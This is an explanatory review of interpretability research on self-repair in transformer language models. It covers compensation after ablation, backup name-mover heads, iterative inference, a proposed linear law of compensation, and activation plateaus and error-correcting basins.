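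*The Hydra Effect* had reported a similar lack of correlation for many whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had hoped that removing a single head would disturb the model less and give cleaner results, but the results were still noisy. They concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation". Ahmad and colleagues later challenged this conclusion, claiming that one simple law governs compensation.

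Some of the noise may come from the method, since the output that a resample ablation inserts can itself distort the computation in later layers. *The Hydra Effect* found substantial differences between substitutes on the same prompt, so it averaged over 15 substitutes. A plot of single tokens mixes this variation with any variation in the repair itself.

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the models were repairing themselves in some purposeful sense. They then found that normalization, an ordinary scaling step, produced part of the effect. This made them suspect that many other cases would also be uninteresting consequences of putting a model into a state that never occurs in training. They do not claim that this explains all of the repair, since normalization left most of it unexplained.

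### The iterative inference hypothesis

The broader iterative inference hypothesis would make self-repair unsurprising. Under this hypothesis, many layers refine a provisional prediction in the residual stream by reducing its remaining error, rather than preparing material for a specific later step. If an early layer fails to make an improvement, the error remains, and the next layer capable of making that improvement can do so instead.

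Rushing and Nanda describe how compensation could work when a model copies names. An early component writes a signal to the residual stream that a name needs copying. Several later heads can copy it, but the first to do so also writes a signal that the task is complete, which keeps the others inactive. If an experimenter removes that first head, the original signal remains without the completion signal, and a later head responds to it by copying the name, so no component has to detect the removal.

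Three of their observations fit this picture. On ordinary text, GPT-2's backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation, so they don't act only as backups. They also start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which suggests that both groups respond to the same signal. Finally, some heads respond to their own output. When the researchers added the output of one GPT-2 Medium head to its input and ran the model again, the head's direct effect fell, as it would if the output were a completion signal. The effect fell further when they added three or five times the output. Other heads wrote more strongly after receiving their own output, and some did a mixture of both.

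Experiments on whole layers give the hypothesis some indirect support. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely worsened a transformer's predictions. Others had already found the same for image-recognition networks with the same additive design. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. If each layer depended on the exact output of the one before, swapping them should have reduced accuracy more.

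Other work tracks how a model's prediction changes across its layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) read out predictions from early layers and found mostly very common words, which later layers replaced with words that suited the context. They call this "Guess-then-Refine". The early readouts are weaker evidence of guessing than the name suggests, because a readout always ranks some token first, even if the layer has not yet formed a prediction. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) concludes that many layers in the second half of the network only adjust the final probabilities and build nothing that later layers use.

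Some computations depend on order, which is evidence against the hypothesis. In the circuit for sentences about Mary and John, certain heads must mark the repeated name before the name movers can avoid it, and a later head cannot do both jobs. Rushing and Nanda also noticed, without a systematic test, that induction heads and the heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to be repaired. They suggest that some tasks may be so fundamental that the model has dedicated heads for them, while others may be too complex for several layers to repeat. Lad and colleagues propose four stages of processing, in which only some layers refine an existing result. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into larger units, and the last ones remove features that no longer help. Iterative inference may therefore describe only part of a network well.

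The argument for iterative inference also risks being circular. Rushing and Nanda use iterative inference to make sense of self-repair, while *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, lists self-repair among the evidence for iterative inference. The two ideas are consistent, but neither can confirm the other without separate evidence. The iterative inference hypothesis is also still too general to count as a mechanistic explanation. It does not identify the completion signal or predict which tokens will be overcorrected, and normalization repair would occur whether or not the hypothesis is true.

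### Layers that oppose their neighbours

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that looks like layers correcting earlier guesses, though the resemblance can be misleading. The study compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in undamaged models, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had written. The pattern was absent at the start of training and grew during it. Patrawala and colleagues interpret it as "propose-and-reject", in which one layer proposes features and the next removes those that do not fit.

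Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested whether the next layer selects what to remove. They removed the previous layer's output from the next MLP's input and measured how much the MLP's opposition weakened. They then repeated this with the previous layer's output at a different token. The MLP opposed the other token's output even more strongly than the current token's. A component that rejected unsuitable outputs should have treated the current token's output differently.

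One proposed explanation for this compensation is the design of the neurons. In many recent models, each MLP neuron has a gate that controls how much of its signal gets through. The usual gate functions are slightly negative when closed, so a closed gate lets through a small, reversed copy of the signal. A neuron that strengthens some direction when its gate is open therefore weakens that direction a little when its gate is closed. These small reductions add up because between 62% and 83% of the gates are closed at any token.

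To check this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training a small Qwen model while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The average cosine between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, while the same extra training with the normal gate left it at −0.170. The opposition between layers therefore depends on the negative part. Removing it also made the model somewhat worse at predicting text.

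This finding bears on self-repair because deleting a layer's output also removes the later opposition to it. Averaged over directions, the next gated MLP cancels 15% to 46% of what an earlier layer has written. Deleting the earlier output would therefore restore a similar share of the lost signal, without any part of the network having to detect the damage. The effect varies greatly between directions, and the MLP amplifies between a fifth and a third of them. Deleting one of those would make the loss worse. This unselective process could contribute both to the average repair and to its noise, although Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured directions in the residual stream rather than the logits of correct tokens. It cannot be the only source of self-repair, since GPT-2 and Pythia show self-repair without gated MLPs.

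### Ablation as a measure of importance

Self-repair makes ablation an ambiguous measure of a component's importance. If a head adds a great deal to the correct logit but removing it changes nothing, the head could be unimportant, or it could be important and fully compensated for. Rushing and Nanda ask which is true but do not settle the question. The total effect of removing a head is enough for deciding which heads to cut to make the model smaller, but it is not a reliable guide to how the intact model works.

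The direct effect is not a safe replacement for ablation. It counts everything a layer writes, but *The Hydra Effect* points out that later layers may erase part of this before it reaches the output. It also misses components that work through later ones. In Chinchilla 7B, the early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them caused large losses.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited damage to the search for circuits. Such a search only has to decide whether a component belongs to the circuit, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. If a head adds 4 to a logit and 70% of its effect is repaired, removing it still lowers the logit by 1.2, which easily distinguishes it from a head that adds 0.1. Mistakes are more likely near the cut-off. If a head adds 0.5 and 80% of its effect is repaired, removing it lowers the logit by only 0.1, so it ranks below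 an unrepaired head that adds 0.2. On a narrow task, the repair may be nearly complete, as it was for GPT-2's name movers, and the search can then miss even a leading component. Automated searches that remove components one at a time, starting with the least important, can make this error at every step.

To reduce the problem, Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most, or freezing the normalization factors during the ablation. Another option is path patching, which changes the signal along one of a component's connections and leaves the others alone.

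*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used a further control in an image-recognition model. It compared ablation with disturbances that matched it in size and position but were unrelated to what the removed block had computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance, so the later parts of that model, at least, were not simply reacting to being pushed into an unfamiliar state.

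## The claim that compensation follows one fixed law

In a preprint of October 2026, Ahmad and two colleagues at Lexsi Labs argue that self-repair has a single explanation, whereas Rushing and Nanda had concluded that it probably doesn't. They claim that a later part of a model always responds to an earlier part in fixed proportion. Ablating the earlier part changes the signal the later part receives, so the later part's contribution changes too, as it would after any other change in the signal. No part of the model has to detect damage or take on a new task.

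### Every replacement value is a dose

The argument starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Suppose that a neuron has the value 4 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint m is 2.5, a value that favours neither statement. The difference D is the partner's value minus the prompt's own, here 1 − 4 = −3. If an experimenter overwrites the neuron with some value v while the model reads the true statement, the dose is

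dose = 2(m − v) / D

- Leaving the neuron at 4 gives a dose of 1, the intact signal.
- Setting it to 2.5 gives a dose of 0, no signal.
- Setting it to 1 gives a dose of −1, a fully reversed signal.
- Setting it to 0 gives 2 × 2.5 / (−3), or about −1.67, which is beyond full reversal.

Here, zero ablation gives the model stronger evidence for the wrong answer than the false statement itself would, even though it looks like the removal of a signal. On the false statement, the neuron's value is 1 and its partner's is 4, so D is +3 and the dose is +1.67. Setting the neuron to zero in that case has the opposite effect and strengthens the signal.

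Mean ablation has a similar problem. If the reference texts contain equal numbers of true and false statements, the dose is about zero on average, but it can be far from zero for a single pair. If the neuron's average over all texts is 2, mean ablation is a dose of −0.33 for the pair above. For a pair with values 2.6 and 2.4, which has the same midpoint, the dose is −5, because the formula divides by a very small difference. The dose of a resample ablation depends on which other prompt supplies the substitute.

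Experimenters who use these methods therefore give each prompt a different dose without choosing it. This might explain some of the scatter that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens. Testing this on their data would first require defining a dose for tokens of ordinary text, which have none because they have no natural partner.

### A straight line instead of a switch

The proposed law describes how much a later part contributes to the correct answer:

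E = own + gamma × dose

Here, E is the later part's contribution to the margin between the correct and the wrong answer, and the dose is the one given to the earlier part. "Own" is the contribution that does not depend on the earlier part, and gamma is the strength and direction of the earlier part's influence.

A later part with own = 1 and gamma = −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model, at dose 1, so it opposes the correct answer. At dose 0 it contributes 1 and supports the answer. At dose −1 it contributes 4. An experimenter who compared only the intact model with the ablated one would see that the contribution had changed from negative to positive and might conclude that a backup had switched on, even though the part followed the same rule throughout.

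Ahmad and colleagues call a part a counterweight if its gamma is negative and a relay if its gamma is positive. A relay passes the signal on, so its contribution falls when the signal weakens. With own = 1 and gamma = 3, its contribution would drop from 4 to 1 as the dose falls from 1 to 0, adding to the damage.

To measure E at a given dose, the researchers run the model on both prompts of a pair. They set the earlier part to the chosen dose on the first prompt and to the dose equally far from the midpoint, on the opposite side, on the second. They then replace the later part's activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second. E is the margin that this replacement removes. It is a total effect, so it includes the later part's effects through components that come after it.

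### The experiment on true and false statements

The main test used instruction-tuned models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model read a statement and had to answer "True" or "False". The researchers made the false statements by replacing the final fact in a true one with another of the same type. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs.

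In each model, the researchers identified a "core" of one or two neurons that strongly influence the verdict. Fully reversing the core reduced the margin, summed over both statements, by 53% to 57%, and they concluded that the core accounts for more than half of the effect. This is probably an overestimate, because reversing the core removes its support for the correct answer and also adds support for the wrong one. If the margin responds linearly, neutralising the core would remove half as much, or about 27%.

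The researchers then looked for later parts that respond to the core. They considered single neurons and similarly narrow channels within attention heads and MLP layers, and called all of these "directions". A direction writes one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation that varies with the input, so its weights show which words it makes more or less likely. Before running any doses, they picked directions whose most affected words included one for truth or falsehood, such as a Llama neuron that lowers the logits of "lie", "lies" and "lying". The selection contained 81 directions that come after a core and can respond to it.

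The researchers fitted each line to measurements at doses 1, 0 and −1. True and false statements shared one gamma but had separate own terms. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a gamma reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers then took measurements at doses ½ and −½, which they had not used in the fits. The held-out R-squared, the proportion of the variation in these new measurements that the lines predicted, ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across models.

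Some of the responses also occur when the models are disturbed in a different way. The researchers trained a small perturbation, spread over all layers, to change the verdict. They then tested 31 directions with the core swap, with the trained perturbation, and with both together. In all three tests, 15 of the directions came to support the correct answer on both kinds of statement. The models showed the same pattern in the same neurons before instruction tuning, so it arises during pretraining.

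For each of the four models, the paper features one counterweight neuron with an especially good fit. Unlike the invented counterweight, which supported the correct answer at dose 0, these four still oppose it when the core's signal is gone, though less strongly, because their own terms are negative. They begin to support the answer only when the experimenter reverses the signal. The fitted line for Qwen's featured neuron reaches zero at a dose of about −1.5, outside the range in which the law is supposed to hold.

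### How straight the lines are

The claim that 68 of 81 directions follow the law is weaker than it sounds, because a direction passed the test if its gamma differed reliably from zero, however poor the fit. One Mistral direction passed with an R-squared of 0.08 in a simpler fit with a single own term. Another, among the strongest counterweights in that model, fitted well at the original three doses, but its line predicted the held-out doses no better than a flat average.

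The held-out doses also lie between doses that Ahmad and colleagues had already measured, so any smooth curve should predict them fairly well. The total squared error, scaled by the measurement noise, was 7,501 for the fitted lines, 1,929 for straight segments joining neighbouring measurements, and 1,188 for a curve with a quadratic term. The responses are measurably curved, though the curvature is small and allowing for it barely changes gamma. Almost any smooth response looks straight over a short enough range, and they concede that the test does not favour a straight line over other smooth shapes.

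Extending the lines to doses outside that range is a better test, and most of them fail it. The responses level off beyond full reversal, and only 10 of the 68 directions stay close to their lines. The researchers therefore claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1, the range of natural activations. This restriction weakens the argument about earlier studies, because standard ablations can easily fall outside the range, as the doses of −1.67 and −5 above do.

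The main reason for measuring several doses was to distinguish a proportional response from a switch, but the mirrored measurement cannot detect every switch. Suppose that a later neuron is silent while the core's value is above 2.5 and becomes active in proportion as the value falls below that, with each unit of activity adding 1 to the margin. For the pair with values 4 and 1, this neuron is silent on the true statement until the dose falls below 0, and then it switches on. E, however, depends on the difference between its activity on the two prompts:

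| Dose | Core on the two prompts | Neuron on the two prompts | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 1 | 0 and 1.5 | −1.5 |
| ½ | 3.25 and 1.75 | 0 and 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| −½ | 1.75 and 3.25 | 0.75 and 0 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 1 and 4 | 1.5 and 0 | 1.5 |

The resulting line is perfectly straight, with a gamma of −1.5. A switch with a threshold far from the midpoint would visibly bend the line, so the result rules out many switches, but not all of them.

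There is also some evidence that the effects of disturbing different neurons interact. In models with two core neurons, disturbing both at a low dose changed the later directions by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone. The paper's reasoning implies that independent proportional responses would add exactly.

### Which directions, and what the weights predict

The sample may not be typical of a model's parts. The researchers found 6,310 truth-related directions in Qwen alone but fitted only 16 of them. They also searched only directions with readable vocabulary, although a part that compensates for damage need not affect any recognisable group of words. They acknowledge that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to a sample chosen this way.

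It is also unclear how much of the total repair the sample supplies. The paper estimates that the compensating directions restored 6% to 11% of the margin destroyed by the intervention in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and 11% to 27% in the versions from before instruction tuning. By a separate calculation, a single Gemma neuron restored 17% to 25%, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. For comparison, the later layers of Chinchilla 7B made up for about 70% of the lost logit after some ablations. Even if several of the fitted lines are good, a large amount of compensation could come from parts that nobody fitted.

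The link to the model's weights is more encouraging. For each direction, the researchers calculated how closely the vector the core writes matches the weights through which the direction reads the residual stream, compared with 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Across all 81 directions, the match had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of gamma (1 would mean identical ordering), and within single models the correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. Since the calculation requires no prompts or interventions, this correlation makes it unlikely that the slopes are merely a product of the experimental procedure.

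But the match predicts only the size of gamma, not its sign. A strong match could belong to a counterweight, which compensates for a loss, or to a relay, which makes it worse. The match also correlates about equally well (0.68 to 0.86) with the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model, so it may partly identify directions that matter for the verdict in general. When the researchers recalculated gamma without data from the intact model, its correlation with the match remained between 0.43 and 0.83.

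### The name-copying heads of GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on parts they had not selected, using the IOI circuit, which completes the sentence about Mary and John. They paired each sentence with a copy in which the two names were swapped, and used the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the published circuit lie in later layers, where they can respond. Seven of them passed a test that required a reliable gamma and no large quadratic term, which was stricter than the test for true and false statements. All seven were counterweights, with a median R-squared of 0.97.

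The slopes differ greatly in size. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, has a gamma of −0.89. Of the other six heads, the third name mover, 10.0, has a gamma of −0.05, and five backup name movers have gammas that add up to −0.31. The much steeper slope of 10.7 fits the earlier account of copy suppression.

Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, was an exception. Its response was clearly curved, and a straight line explained only 41% of its variation. The researchers suspected that it receives much of the core's signal indirectly through 10.7. When they controlled 10.7 together with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became almost straight, with an R-squared of 0.97, while the other heads changed little. This is good evidence for that route, but it also shows that the law is flexible, since adding an intermediate part to the core can turn a failed prediction into a successful one.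 The researchers' prediction could have failed here, but adding parts until a line appeared would not test the law.

### Standing opposition or recruited backup

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backup heads as dormant until the removal of the name movers recruits them. Ahmad and colleagues describe some of the same heads as counterweights that were already active before the ablation, which only releases them.

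The two experiments measure different things, so a head could score high on one measure and low on the other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* deletes three name movers and measures how much this increases the damage from losing another head. Ahmad and colleagues leave two name movers in place, shift their output towards the other name, and measure the effect of swapping a later head's activation between two sentences.

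Where the results overlap, they count against a switch that turns on only when the network is damaged. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the backups responded more strongly as more of the name movers were removed.

But as a group, the backups already support the correct name in the intact model, with a direct contribution of 0.57. A negative gamma does not contradict this. It means only that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens, which can happen in two ways. In the following invented example, both heads have a gamma of −1:

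| | Intact model (dose 1) | No signal from the core (dose 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A brake that loosens (own = 0) | −1 | 0 |
| A helper that does more (own = 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The paper's definition counts both as counterweights, although only the brake opposes the answer. The overlap also appears in its data, where one Mistral counterweight has an own term of 0.30 and a gamma of −0.08, so on average it supports the correct verdict at every dose between −1 and 1. In GPT-2, head 10.7 resembles the brake because it lowers the logit for "Mary". The backup heads look more like helpers that the name movers hold back, which agrees with the earlier evidence from their weights.

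"Standing opposition" therefore describes copy suppression well but is misleading for the backups. In their case, the name movers' influence on them is the standing element. "Recruited" describes the backups reasonably well if recruitment can be gradual, and Ahmad and colleagues themselves still refer to "backup recruitment" and a "reserve" in their appendices.

### Three estimates of normalization's share

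The two accounts also appear to disagree with Rushing and Nanda about how much compensation comes from the final normalization. The percentages refer to different quantities:

| Study | Disturbance | Quantity of which normalization has a share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of single heads on ordinary text | The head's original direct effect | Around 30% |
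| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Zero ablation of three name movers in GPT-2 small | Growth in the backup heads' importance | About 20% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Shifting core neurons towards the opposite verdict | Change in one later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |

The figure of 4.5% comes from an audit of one neuron in each of three models, with 50 pairs of statements per model. Rescaling multiplies every direct contribution by the same positive number, so it can change a contribution's size but not its sign. Normalization alone therefore could not have moved Gemma's featured neuron from −1.42 to +1.22 on true statements.

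The researchers measured the change in scale at each dose to see how much of the observed change rescaling could explain. The share was largest in Qwen at a dose of −7, far outside the range of the law. There the scale fell by 11%, which would have moved the neuron's contribution of −2.86 by about 0.31, or 4.5% of the observed change of 6.94. Within the range of the law, rescaling could never explain more than 0.6%.

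This does not refute the higher estimates, because Rushing and Nanda counted the effect of rescaling on the whole logit, whereas the audit counts only its effect on one neuron's contribution. Suppose the margin is 10 and a neuron contributes −0.5. A 2% increase in scale adds 0.2 to the margin but changes the neuron's contribution by only 0.01. If the ablated part had contributed 1 to the margin, normalization would have restored a fifth of it, but an audit of the neuron would have detected almost none of that effect.

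The disturbances also differ. Deleting a head usually shortens the final vector. Replacing a neuron's value with one from the opposite verdict may not shorten it, and a large dose can lengthen it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to deletions, for which they still recommend freezing the normalization.

### A law or a mechanism

For comparison, a steel spring and a rubber band both pull back roughly in proportion to how far they are stretched, as long as the stretch is small. The same equation describes both, but steel resists because of the bonds between its atoms, and rubber mainly because its tangled molecules resist being straightened. The equation is accurate and useful, but it doesn't explain why either material is stiff.

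The law of compensation similarly assigns each direction its own slope without explaining what produces it. Copy suppression largely explains the slope for head 10.7. MLP neurons do not attend to anything, so their slopes must arise differently. Another source of negative slopes could be the slightly negative output of closed gates, which makes neighbouring layers oppose each other in some models. The same equation may therefore cover several mechanisms, which is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's view that no single mechanism is responsible.

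The paper's appendix on normalization explicitly leaves open whether a direction compensates because its own activation changes or because later components treat its output differently. The paper therefore locates and measures the compensation but does not explain how it works.

Ahmad and colleagues go beyond curve-fitting in two ways. They use the weights to predict roughly which directions respond most strongly, and in the experiment on head 11.10 they traced a specific route and confirmed it by intervention. Predicting the sign of gamma from the weights would be a considerable advance, because it would identify in advance which parts compensate for a loss and which amplify it. Predicting how much repair follows an ordinary ablation on ordinary text would be a harder test. The experiments so far cover two tasks that each depend on a single choice between two answers, and Ahmad and colleagues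 leave open whether the law holds when a model generates longer text.

No reply or independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026, and Ahmad and colleagues plan to release their code only with the final version of the paper. The closest thing to outside support is a concurrent paper by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. According to Ahmad and colleagues, it reports that interactions between components on the name-completion task grow in proportion to the size of the intervention. This is consistent with a proportional response but does not test whether such responses account for self-repair as a whole.

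## Activations that return towards normal after a disturbance

Ablation removes a component's output. An experimenter can also leave every component working and shift the residual stream, to test whether later layers preserve, amplify or reduce the shift. In many trained language models, a small shift at an early layer has surprisingly little effect on the late layers.

In a typical experiment, the researcher runs a model on a short text, changes the vector at the last token after an early layer, and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The researcher then compares a late layer's activation, or the output, with that of an undisturbed run. Adding something to a vector usually changes its length as well as its direction, so many studies rotate it instead:

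disturbed vector = cos(angle) × original vector + sin(angle) × original length × new direction

The new direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the original vector. Rotating the vector by 40° moves it by 68% of its length.

Any network might respond weakly to such a shift, so a small effect alone is not evidence of correction. Researchers therefore compare it with the effects of shifts in untrained models, in other directions, or from artificial starting vectors.

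### Activation plateaus and stable regions

The first report came from Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They rotated early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions and measured the shift in next-token probabilities as a KL divergence. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They called this flat region around a natural activation an activation plateau. They found no plateau when they started from artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution. Rotating towards another natural activation changed the output sooner than rotating in a random direction, but Heimersheim later wrote that baseline effects may explain much of this difference.

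Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differed only in their last word and blended their activations after the first layer, moving from one to the other in small steps. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very", the model's output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then hardly changed again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The researchers concluded that the first two prompts lie in separate "stable regions" and the other two in the same one.

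Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models, the output changed along an almost straight line, so the transformer design alone does not produce plateaus. The jump in output grew steeper with training and was steeper in larger models. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, although a later study found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

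An artificial activation can resemble a natural one in some respects and still lack a full plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) assembled activations from SAE latents, matching how often the latents are normally active and how similar their directions are. They then pushed natural activations in equal steps towards various targets. The late layers changed fastest after an average of 41 steps for natural targets, 43 for assembled activations and 52 for random points. The assembled activations therefore behaved almost like natural ones as targets, but when the researchers started from them instead, the plateaus were weaker than those around natural activations.

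### Where the flattening happens

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the plateaus through the layers of GPT-2 Large, again by moving between two prompts. Each layer made the flat stretches a little flatter and the jump between them a little sharper. The effect depended mostly on the number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement, though early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

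They then froze one type of component at a time, fixing its output at the average over all the steps between the two prompts. Freezing the attention layers made little difference, but freezing the MLP layers eliminated the plateaus, so the flattening depends on how MLP outputs change. This result doesn't show which neurons matter. It is also less specific than it looks, because once the MLP outputs are fixed, most of the remaining variation comes from the blended vector itself, which travels along the residual stream and would give a nearly straight line in any model.

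Further measurements showed that the MLP layers were most sensitive to small changes in their input where the jump occurred, and that more neurons than usual switched between positive and negative there. But the edge of a region is unlikely to depend on any single neuron. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of MLP gates switched along a path between two prompts that crossed only one visible boundary.

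### Cleaning up interference

One theory predicts that disturbances in some directions should end a plateau sooner than disturbances in others. It assumes that a model represents each feature, a property of the text such as "French" or "about money", as a direction in the residual stream. A space of 4,096 dimensions can contain only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it can contain many more that are nearly at right angles. Under the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions.

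Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. If the directions for "French" and "about money" have a cosine of 0.1, a French text that scores 1 on the first also scores 0.1 on the second, even if it isn't about money. These traces can add up when many features are active. Hänni and colleagues argued mathematically in 2024 that a network computing with such features must keep removing the traces while preserving the real signals. A shift in a random direction resembles interference because it adds a little to many features, so later layers should damp it more than a shift along a single feature.

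In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the residual stream at layer 2 and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 starting activations (anchors) from five-token pieces of web text. They obtained candidate features by averaging the activation differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these contrastive directions, 14 for concepts, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages.

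For each direction, they recorded the rotation at which the late activation had changed by a set amount. They then rotated towards mixtures of two directions and fitted this curve to the points where the plateau broke:

(x / x₁)ᵖ + (y / y₁)ᵖ = 1

Here x and y are the amounts of each direction in the mixture when the plateau breaks, and x₁ and y₁ are the amounts needed when each direction is used alone. If p is 2, the curve is an ellipse, and an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions breaks the plateau at the same total displacement as either direction alone. If p is above 2, the mixture has to go further, approaching 41% further as p grows and the curve nears a square.

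| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra displacement for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO (found by searching for large effects) | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Main axes of variation (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

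The last column follows from the mean exponent, assuming two equally sensitive directions. The differences are small for a pair, but they could matter more when a disturbance is spread over many features. In the study's model, the effect of a shift depends on the sum of the p-th powers of its components. A shift of size 1 along a single feature gives a sum of 1 for any p. A shift of the same size spread over 100 features, with 0.1 on each, gives a sum of 1 when p = 2 but only about 0.5 when p = 2.3. The experiments tested pairs of directions, so the larger difference for 100 features is an extrapolation.

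The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and when the researchers changed the layers, distance measure, threshold or source of text. When they gradually turned the contrastive directions into random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The differences between random pairs are a particularly useful control because they come from real activations but do not isolate a concept.

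An exponent above 2 does not prove that a direction is a feature. For a single pair, the exponent could also exceed 2 because the two directions have partly opposite effects on the late layers and so partly cancel when mixed. Such cases should balance out over hundreds of pairs unless the contrastive directions systematically oppose one another. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that preliminary searches for directions with the highest exponents turned up some that did not otherwise behave like features.

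The study tested the method on a two-layer network with known features, which removes noise from its input and stores 4, 8 or 16 features per neuron. True feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6, so the values in language models may be low because the candidate features are imperfect. The small network corrects disturbances because its designer made each neuron squash its input and cube the result, which turns 1 into 0.44 but 0.1 into only 0.001. The study did not identify anything that plays this role in a language model.

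### Natural and synthetic activations

An October 2026 study by researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared starting points instead of directions. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, worked with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared natural activations with three kinds of synthetic ones:

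- Norm-matched activations have random directions and lengths typical of natural activations.
- Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different natural activation.
- Gaussian activations are random draws with the same averages and correlations between coordinates as natural ones.

Natural activations usually grew moderately in length as they passed through the layers, while shuffled and Gaussian ones grew less and often shrank. At the best layer of each model, this difference alone separated natural from Gaussian activations with a ROC-AUC of 0.965 to 0.997. The ROC-AUC varied greatly between layers, however, and fell to 0.478 near the end of Qwen, which is no better than guessing.

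Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic activations into Llama and found that the activations' growth gradually approached the natural rate over the following layers. They interpret this as movement into more natural regions of activation space. The evidence is indirect, since a vector can grow at a normal rate and still be abnormal in other ways. Each layer also adds its own output, so the inserted vector makes up a shrinking share of the residual stream even if nothing removes it.

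The researchers also rotated one natural activation into another and measured how far the output of several later layers moved with each small turn. The output moved slowly near both activations and quickly in between. They call the slow regions basins and the fast stretch a barrier. Synthetic pairs usually had no barrier between them. On 128 new natural pairs, barrier height distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with a ROC-AUC of 0.938 to 0.996. The speed profiles for a single layer showed no significant difference, which fits the gradual flattening in GPT-2 Large.

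Because of these basins, a disturbed activation may end up normal without returning to its original state. A small shift leaves it in its original basin, and the later layers reduce the shift's effect. A shift across a barrier puts it in another natural region, where the same process moves it further from its starting point. In Llama, for example, rotating an English activation towards Chinese produced an English next token before the barrier and a Chinese one beyond it.

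Finlayson and colleagues used this to choose steering strengths. For each English token, they added just enough of an English-to-Chinese vector to reach the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On Wikipedia text, the model then produced a non-Chinese token 10.6% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the best fixed strength. On other web text, the figures were 6.6% and 8.2%. Choosing the ideal strength for every token by trial would have given 4.4% and 3.9%, so the basin method achieved about a tenth of the possible improvement over a fixed strength on Wikipedia and a little over a third on the other text. The basins therefore predict something about the output, but this experiment did not test whether the layers correct errors.

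The researchers describe the work as largely exploratory. They compare the basins to the knees of a mechanical walker, which can keep it walking downhill without any control. The mechanism they propose is more like the marble in a bowl than the thermostat.

### The fading of an injected direction

If later layers remove a disturbance, its trace should shrink from layer to layer. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) looked for this while studying whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can report an injected concept. The researchers added a concept's vector to the residual stream and compared the activations at each later layer with those from an undisturbed run. The cosine similarity between the two sets of activations rose back towards 1, and the component of their difference along the injected direction fell exponentially. The researchers conclude that the network actively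 weakens disturbances.

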